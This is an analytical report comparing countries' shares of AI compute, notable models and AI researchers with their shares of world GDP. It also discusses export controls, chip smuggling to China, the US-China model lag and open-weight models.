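AI compute is better than a readiness score for testing whether capability follows economic size, because a country's share of the world's compute can be compared directly with its share of world GDP. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million. Most published figures on this subject rely on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, so an error in its data will tend to recur in sources that look independent.

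### National shares compared with GDP

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, with added data on domestic production. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where they join each processor to its memory, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The chips therefore have to cross a border to reach a data centre anywhere else, so Epoch can use trade records to estimate where they went.

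Customs records are imperfect because smugglers mislabel goods and one country may assemble chips into servers that another installs. But they capture small, unannounced installations that a list of known data centres would miss.

The table shows each country's share of compute divided by its share of world GDP, using IMF figures for GDP in 2025. A ratio of 1 means that a country's compute is in proportion to the size of its economy.

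| | Share of AI compute | Share of GDP, market rates | Ratio | Share of GDP, purchasing power parity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 26% | 2.8 | 14.6% | 4.9 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 0.6 | 19.6% | 0.5 |
| All other countries | 18% | 57% | 0.3 | 65.8% | 0.3 |

Market exchange rates give the fairer comparison of GDP here, because chips sell at a world price. At those rates the American economy is about 1.53 times the size of China's, but the United States has 7.2 times the compute. Based on these two countries alone, the elasticity of compute with respect to GDP would be log 7.2/log 1.53, or about 4.6. The American lead in compute is also far larger than its lead in power on Beckley's measure, which puts the United States at 2.3 times China's level.

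Two countries are too few to establish a general rule. The others fit the pattern on average, since they all have smaller economies than China and a lower combined ratio. But that average covers both countries with large data-centre industries and more than a hundred with almost no AI compute.

Figures for other places are scarce. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, puts the European Union's share of AI computing power at less than 5 percent. The EU produces about 18 percent of world GDP at market rates, so the ratio of its computing share to its GDP share is below 0.3. The note also gives China 15 percent rather than 10, probably because it uses an older list of known computing clusters.

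China has a much larger share of the world's AI chips than of its AI computing power. It has about 18 percent of the chips, as 何 reports, which is almost exactly its share of world GDP. The average AI chip in China must therefore be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to the same report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicts that the country will have 80 percent of the world's computing power by 2028 (IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026)). For that to happen, its share of new compute would have to rise a little further, to above 80 percent.

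### Rankings that count unbuilt data centres

Some widely shared rankings give a very different order. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts India sixth with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, China seventh with 400,000 and Britain eighth with 120,000. A chart on the website Voronoi, which appears to use the same data, gives the leaders' totals as 39.6 million for the United States, more than 23 million for the United Arab Emirates, over 7 million for Saudi Arabia and 5.1 million for South Korea.

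These numbers can't be for working data centres, because the American figure alone is more than twice the 2026 AI Index's total for the whole world, 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026.

This is probably because the rankings include planned sites. In Epoch AI's database of computing clusters, two planned sites in Abu Dhabi account for 20 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of the Emirati total. A single planned cluster accounts for South Korea's 5.1 million. About half of the American total probably comes from a Meta campus that Epoch AI labels a rumour and rates as unlikely.

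China ranks so low because outsiders know little about its plans. Federal Reserve (2026) staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters for that reason, and they treat the figures for its existing clusters as a lower bound. The rankings therefore compare announced clusters in some countries with installed ones in China, so the Emirates' large lead over China is not strong evidence that AI is reordering states.

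Even careful sources can mix finished and unfinished capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, describes more than 60 very large sites, built or under construction, of which China has three. The sites' combined capacity is about 12 million H100-equivalents, which Liang equates to 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. But that would put the world total at about 44 million, more than twice Epoch's estimate from May. Some of the 12 million presumably belongs to unfinished sites.

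### From public supercomputers to private data centres

Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing. Governments paid for most of the largest machines, which scientists used for tasks like forecasting the weather and simulating nuclear weapons. Japan had the world's fastest supercomputer in 2002, 2011 and 2020. In June 2020 its Fugaku machine alone provided nearly a fifth of the combined performance of the Top500 list, about three times Japan's share of world GDP, which was about 6 percent. That is slightly higher than the ratio of the United States' share of AI compute to its share of world GDP today.

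By May 2025, Epoch AI found that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom played marginal roles in AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) attributes about 75 percent of the computing performance in its data to the United States and 15 percent to China. These shares are rough because the data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing. Some of the apparent fall of Japan and Germany comes from a change in what researchers count, because the Top500 ranking of supercomputers leaves out many private machines and tests more precise arithmetic than AI needs.

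Companies' share of AI supercomputing performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. If the trends they observed continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware, nearly Hungary's annual GDP.

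Public budgets are small compared with the cost of AI data centres. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) report in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* that the EU has committed about $7.5 billion to its joint supercomputing programme for 2021 to 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The EU programme's seven-year budget would pay for about a fifth of one.

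Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations from chip sales. These calculations cover chips from five makers and miss some owners. Epoch AI also ranks chips by their theoretical maximum speed, which can differ from their actual performance.

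The change in ownership helps explain why compute has become so much more concentrated than GDP. A government pays for a supercomputer out of one country's taxes, which limits spending roughly in proportion to that country's economy. A hyperscaler collects money from customers and investors around the world and can spend much of it at home. For example, a German company that rents computing from Amazon helps pay for American data centres.

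Economic size doesn't fully explain where hyperscalers come from, though. The EU's economy is slightly larger than China's at market rates and its people are much richer, but all five hyperscalers are American. Their success is therefore closer to one observation than to five, and it can't show that large, rich economies generally produce such companies.

Older public machines still matter for science. Bianchini and colleagues examined more than five million papers on AI and found that the EU remains competitive in research that combines AI with supercomputing. They estimate that such papers have a 16 percent chance of introducing a new term that later researchers adopt, compared with about 5 percent for papers that use neither. The researchers acknowledge that better-funded scientists may simply have more access to supercomputers. Only about 1 percent of AI papers mention using a supercomputer,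 so a country can do much AI research without large machines.

### Territory, owner and chip supplier

A government can regulate, tax or close a data centre on its own territory. It can also give orders to a company based there, even when the company's machines are abroad. And if its companies make the chips, or the tools for making them, it can stop them from supplying more. These powers often belong to different governments. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models back to China. Malaysia controlled the site and the United States controlled the supply of the chips, which were Nvidia's, but Chinese engineers were using them.

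*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), the first Oxford census of cloud regions (local groups of rentable data centres), divides countries into three groups: those with chips suited to training AI models, those whose chips are better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries with no AI chips in the public cloud. In a newer Oxford census of nine American, Chinese and European providers, 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, in 33 countries (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*). Twenty-four of those countries had hardware for training. Brazil was the only one of the 24 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

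Access has spread a little by this measure. According to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips in the first census and 48 of 132 in the later one. Their share fell from 49 to 36 percent, although some of that fall may be due to the inclusion of three European providers.

Counting regions greatly understates concentration, because regions can be any size. The United States has 26 of the 132 regions, or 20 percent, but 72 percent of the compute. The census is good evidence of where customers can find AI chips nearby, but it can't reliably indicate how much AI a country could train or run. It also leaves out companies' private data centres and small local cloud providers.

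*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Weighted by investment, American companies operate 48 percent of them. If that share held for all AI compute outside the United States, which is 28 percent of the world's total, American companies would run about 13 percent of the world's total abroad. Adding the 72 percent located in the United States gives 85 percent, minus whatever foreign companies run in the United States. This is a rough guide, because the paper measures investment rather than compute and the result is described in the paper as an initial estimate.

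Through its control over operators, the American government could order the company running a data centre in another country to cut off a customer there. Export controls can stop a shipment of chips, but they do little about chips that have already arrived. Richardson and colleagues point out that building a data centre at home does not guarantee the host country control over it.

The Oxford researchers consider a country fully sovereign in compute only if it has data centres on its territory and a domestic company runs them. Only the United States, China and a few European countries meet that standard in their census.

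**Chip supplier.** Nvidia holds an estimated 88 percent of the market for AI graphics processors, according to TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy*. Its share of all AI compute is lower, at just over 60 percent in Epoch AI's data on chip production, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. All three companies are American, so a European cloud provider that avoids American ownership will probably still depend on American chip designs.

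But the United States does not control the whole supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. It needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Taiwan and the Netherlands together produce about 2 percent of world GDP. Their role is some of the best evidence that small economies can matter far more in AI than their size suggests.

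It's harder to say how much power this gives their governments, because a supplier can be indispensable and still have little freedom to use that position. The Netherlands has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, but it did so under American pressure. Taiwan could do enormous damage by withholding chips, but it would also wreck its own main industry and offend the United States, which it relies on for protection. A disruption would also hurt some countries more than others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

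*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 elements of the AI supply chain and finds similar mismatches elsewhere. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through foreign factories and other foreign operations in the country. Liu and Turobov warn that a headquarters or factory in a country does not by itself show that the government is in control.

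### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, has compared countries that produce computing power to oil producers. If the comparison held, poor countries with cheap energy could become important suppliers and gain power relative to other states, as some oil producers did.

Lokshin's World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) tests this with a model of trade in computing across 85 countries. Each country can produce computing up to its capacity, at a cost that depends on hardware, electricity and buildings. Selling it abroad adds two costs. One is latency, the delay while data travel, which Lokshin treats as an "iceberg" cost, as though part of the cargo melted on the way. The other is a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost that arises when a buyer distrusts the country where the data centre is. This premium depends on both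 countries, so a seller may be acceptable to one buyer and not to another.

Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost of computing, and chips cost much the same everywhere. If a unit of computing costs $1.00, electricity, cooling and buildings account for roughly 10 cents. A country that halves those expenses saves only 5 cents, and it loses 10 cents if a buyer demands a 10 percent discount because of political risk. Across the 85 countries, production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent.

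Interest rates can matter more than electricity prices. A company in a developing country that borrows locally may pay an interest rate 10 percentage points higher than an American hyperscaler does. Lokshin calculates that this adds about $0.29 to the hourly cost of using a chip, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a chip and its share of the server cost $25,000, a plausible price, the extra interest is $2,500 a year, or $0.285 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

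When distrust is included, developing countries lose nearly all their potential sales to rich ones. Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of institutional credibility. He uses that term for enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and political alignment with buyers.

Actual investment fits this reasonably well. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, although their costs are average. Rich countries hold 77 percent of the world's colocation capacity, which is data-centre space that companies rent for their own machines.

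Location and market size are possible reasons besides distrust. Malaysia is next to Singapore, which is a major hub for internet cables but has little spare land, while India and Brazil have large home markets. The model's results also depend on the size of the sovereignty premium, which is hard to observe. Armenia is a partial exception. It is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment, equal to about 15 percent of its yearly output. This shows that a small country can attract a large project, although one project isn't evidence that many others could.

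If Lokshin is right, compute will tend to go to countries that already have competent governments and cheap capital. This supports the idea that AI capability follows existing power, but through state capacity and income rather than total output. It also gives the United States and its allies an advantage that no economic statistic measures, because they are the largest buyers and can choose which countries to trust. Some Gulf states avoid most of these obstacles because they have cheap energy, plentiful capital and close ties to Washington.

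### Export controls and smuggling

China's low share of compute is partly a result of American policy. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with them. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. It lifted that requirement in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. The controls also cover chips made outside the United States with American technology, including those made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

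Many chips reach China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many in two ways. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news reports allege were smuggled, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Discounting doubtful cases and allowing for undetected smuggling gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by their typical sales, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

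The two methods should agree, because every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold. But the range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators catch between 10 and 80 percent of it, and the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling if they catch 10 percent as if they catch 80 percent.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the accusations. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not all have gone to China.

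Trade statistics provide some independent support. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) uses Chinese government records and company data to trace other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

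Smuggled chips add substantially to China's computing power, but its share of the world total remains below its share of the world economy. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. The table adds estimates of smuggled chips to that figure and compares the results with a world total of about 20 million.

| Amount smuggled | China's total | Share of world compute | Ratio to GDP share |
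|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 6% | 0.4 |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% | 0.4 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9% | 0.5 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 14% | 0.8 |

Even by the highest estimate, China has less compute than its GDP predicts, and Chinese figures support this. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that a Chinese industry conference put national AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, or about 1,000 H100 chips at the precision the conference used, so the Chinese figure equals roughly 800,000 H100s. The research company IDC expected the total to pass 1,000 exaflops by the end of the year, which is close to Epoch's figure for legal and domestic chips.

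These totals understate how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because they leave out what those companies rent. With some exceptions, American rules allow Chinese customers to rent advanced chips in other countries. Counting by location assigns that computing power to the host country, such as Malaysia or Singapore, while counting by ownership assigns it to the cloud company.

The Chinese government is also keeping chips out. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November 2026, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates about as fast, so the stockpile equals about a third of all the compute China had at the end of 2025. China had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports, most likely because it wants Chinese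 companies to buy Chinese chips.

Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips, because Nvidia's output is growing quickly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures are forecasts and estimates about a secretive company, but Huawei would have to produce many times more than expected to fill the gap.

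Export controls can't be the main reason for the American lead, however. Companies in Germany, France and Japan can buy Nvidia's best chips with few restrictions, yet the EU has even less compute relative to the size of its economy than China does. Without the controls, China would probably have a larger share of the world's compute, perhaps close to its share of world GDP, but the United States would still have a far larger share of compute than of GDP.

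## Which countries produce leading models and attract researchers

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but the gap in important models is much smaller, so chips alone do not decide who can build advanced AI. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand using criteria such as technical advances, historical significance and citations. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors worked at an institution there. The table compares the counts for 2025, when the list had 95 models, with IMF GDP figures.

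| | Notable models | Share of models | Share of GDP, market rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 53% | 26% | 2.0 |
| China | 30 | 32% | 17% | 1.9 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 3.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1% | 3.4% | 0.3 |
| France | 1 | 1% | 2.9% | 0.4 |
| Canada | 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1% | 0.4% | 2.9 |

The United States and China produced about the same number of notable models relative to GDP. Based on these two countries alone, the elasticity of notable models with respect to GDP is about 1.2, compared with 4.6 for compute. Two years earlier, when the United States had 61 notable models and China had 15, the elasticity for models was about 3.3.

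The smaller counts depend heavily on single companies and on how models are assigned to countries. LG's research arm produced four of South Korea's five models, so one company accounts for most of the country's high ratio. Britain is credited with only one model, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI labels its Gemini models as both American and British in its own data. If Britain shared the credit for all 12 of Google's notable models in 2025, it would have up to 13 and rank third.

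Counting only frontier models also changes the picture. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models just behind them. China is therefore less exposed to the failure of any one company.

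### China's models and America's money

China is the best test of whether money and chips determine which countries produce leading models, because it has a huge economy and many researchers but much less AI funding and far fewer chips than the United States.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates, share of world, 2025 | 26% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
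| AI compute, share of world, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7.2 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in AI, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 1.1 |

The investment figures leave out Chinese state money. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, points to government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to further state priorities. These funds put an estimated $912 billion into all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023, an average of $38 billion a year. If a fifth of that yearly average had gone to AI, China's total would be about $20 billion, and American investment would be 14 times China's instead of 23 times. If all of it had gone to AI, American investment would still be nearly six times China's.

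Private investment figures also exclude what large companies spend out of their own revenue. That spending is very large in the United States, so including it could widen the gap again. Chinese developers also have less revenue to draw on. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points on the voting website Arena. That gap implies an almost even split of votes between them. It equals 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score, but the percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce it to 1.6 percent without changing the predicted votes.

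Two models can also receive nearly equal votes while differing greatly in ability. If most questions are easy, both will answer well and people will choose between them on style. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena scores by privately testing several versions of a model and by training on Arena data. The 2.7 percent gap is good evidence that people like Chinese chatbots nearly as much as American ones, but weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult work.

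### DeepSeek and the cost of training

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1. By February R1 was within five Arena points of the best American model. American technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value as investors wondered whether developers would need so many expensive chips.

Much of the excitement was about a cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published this figure in December 2024 for V3, the model on which it built R1. The company multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

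Estimates of training compute avoid some of these accounting problems. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and includes scores from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
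| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |

DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3's score with about one-ninetieth of the compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fairer comparison because Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly higher, so R1 was still efficient. But seven months after R1, OpenAI released a model with about the same score and compute, which shows that this efficiency was not unique to China.

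The episode also didn't show that chips had stopped mattering. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, and American private investment in AI rose from $109.1 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in 2025. LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026, is better evidence that China can manage without American chips. According to Gul, Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage there depends partly on price, so the ranking doesn't show that LongCat matched the best American models.

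A low training cost does not guarantee a low cost for users. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By spring 2026, however, a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last time the leading American model was at most one point ahead. In December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3. American models had passed that level in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so China was about eight months behind. From 2023 to 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

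CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, also found a lag of about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, so that

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time, a much larger gap than Arena's votes suggest.

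On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the mathematics tests, but it solved 46 percent of the unpublished abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests are probably more reliable. CAISI works for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

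In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 beat every American model at designing web pages on Arena and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which is quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

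K3 did far worse at hacking, which may matter more than web design for a question about national power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, places it significantly below the latest frontier models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

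By autumn the gap in general scores had narrowed further, from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate cited in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, but it also quotes a former head of a Chinese government research institute who sees weaknesses in Chinese models' demanding reasoning and tool use. China's outlook may be worse than its current scores. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop models being copied.

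China's lag in late 2026 is therefore probably a few months on everyday tasks and longer on the hardest ones. These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any lead a developer has in unreleased ones.

A shorter lag also doesn't always mean that the follower is closer in ability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points. But Epoch AI also reported that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. If the lag really was four months, American models had probably been improving faster than before, so the followers would be fewer months behind but have just as many points to make up.

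### Open-weight models and distillation

An open-weight model lets a poor state use a model it could not afford to build. K3, which Moonshot announced as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which might cost about $900,000 with their servers. Almost any government could afford that. Serving millions of people would take far more chips, but an intelligence agency or a tax office could do a lot with one copy.

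A poor state that downloads a published model gains in absolute terms, but its neighbours can download the same model. States' ranking will then depend on which of them have more chips to run it and better people to adapt it, which favours richer countries. The poor state would also rely on a few companies, mostly Chinese, to keep publishing their best models.

The gap between open and closed models on Arena fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026. By contrast, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British testing institute estimated a lag of six to ten months at the start of 2025 and four to seven months more recently.

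Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, is a second way to catch up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), that is about 32 billion tokens, or roughly a thousandth of what a leading model trains on. These exchanges can't have replaced most of the training, but they could have helped a lot at the end, when developers use small amounts of high-quality text to teach a model how to reason or use tools.

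According to The Decoder, K3's poor cyber results support the accusation. The results may be poor because American developers restrict what their models reveal about hacking, which leaves less for a competitor to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills, so this is weak evidence.

Distillation is a form of copying, so a country that is behind still needs its own research to take the lead. China does a great deal of that research, while most poor states do very little.

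### France, South Korea, Canada and the UAE

France's Mistral is the strongest developer outside the United States and China in Stanford HAI's comparison of leading companies. Its best model had 1,416 Arena points in March 2026, 8 fewer than DeepSeek's and 87 fewer than the best American model. The best American model had 1,405 points in February 2025, so Mistral was about a year behind. Epoch AI's index shows a similar gap, but with less certainty. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored about as well as the best American models of summer 2024, but its error range extends almost down to the score of GPT-4, which was then more than two years old.

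Money is one reason. The €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, was a record for a European AI company but less than 1 percent of American private investment in AI that year.

South Korea has more notable models than France, but none of its companies appears in the same Arena comparison, so its lag is harder to estimate. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including LG's, to develop national models with public support, much as it once backed a few large business groups in older industries. South Korean companies also make most of the memory that AI chips need, an advantage France lacks.

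Canada helped start the current wave of AI but has kept only part of the benefit. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition model that led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Google bought their company the next year. Canada's main developer of language models, Cohere, sells mostly to businesses and does not compete for the top of general model rankings.

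The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money but few researchers. Its Falcon models were among the best open-weight models in 2023, but Stanford HAI does not list the country among the producers of notable models in 2025. That year, Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Using Qwen saved most of the cost of training, but it also made the Emirati model's quality depend on that of a Chinese model.

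These four countries show that small and middle-sized economies can build respectable models. However, none has come as close to the frontier as China. If scale is the reason, money alone may not be enough for the UAE to do so.

### Where AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo, an American think tank, examined where researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and where they worked. Among the top fifth, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The American lead in employment had shrunk since 2019, when the shares were 59 percent and 11 percent. It was still large among the top 2 percent, of whom 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China.

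China now seems able to train and keep many of the AI researchers it needs. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the backgrounds of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

For other countries, Stanford HAI uses figures from the data company Zeki, which identifies leading AI authors and inventors from their papers, data and models. Zeki does not cover China.

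| | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 50 |
| India | 50,460 | 3 | – |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | – |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | – |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | – |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 12 | 5 |

A dash means that Stanford HAI does not list the country as a producer of notable models. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person, far more than the United States, but less than a tenth as many in total. Many researchers in Zurich work for American companies such as Google, whose models usually count as American.

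Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. But the only migration data it shows are for net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if monthly arrivals fell from 500 to 395 between 2017 and 2025 while monthly departures rose from 264 to 369, the net gain would drop from 236 to 26, or by 89 percent, although arrivals had fallen by only 21 percent.

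The twelve-month average of the American net flow was 26 people in 2025, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. These averages appear to be of monthly figures, so the United States was still gaining about 300 people a year, more than any other country in the data, but this added only 0.14 percent to its total. Some of the latest drop may be temporary, because Zeki may not record a move until the researcher publishes from the new address.

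People who no longer move to the United States don't seem to be going to any single rival. Britain had the next largest net gain, at about 5 a month, followed by Saudi Arabia with 3. Canada had a net loss of 7 and India a net loss of 17. A long decline in arrivals would hurt the United States more than most countries, because so many of its best researchers came from abroad. The effect on its models could take years to appear.

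### Talent or GDP as a predictor

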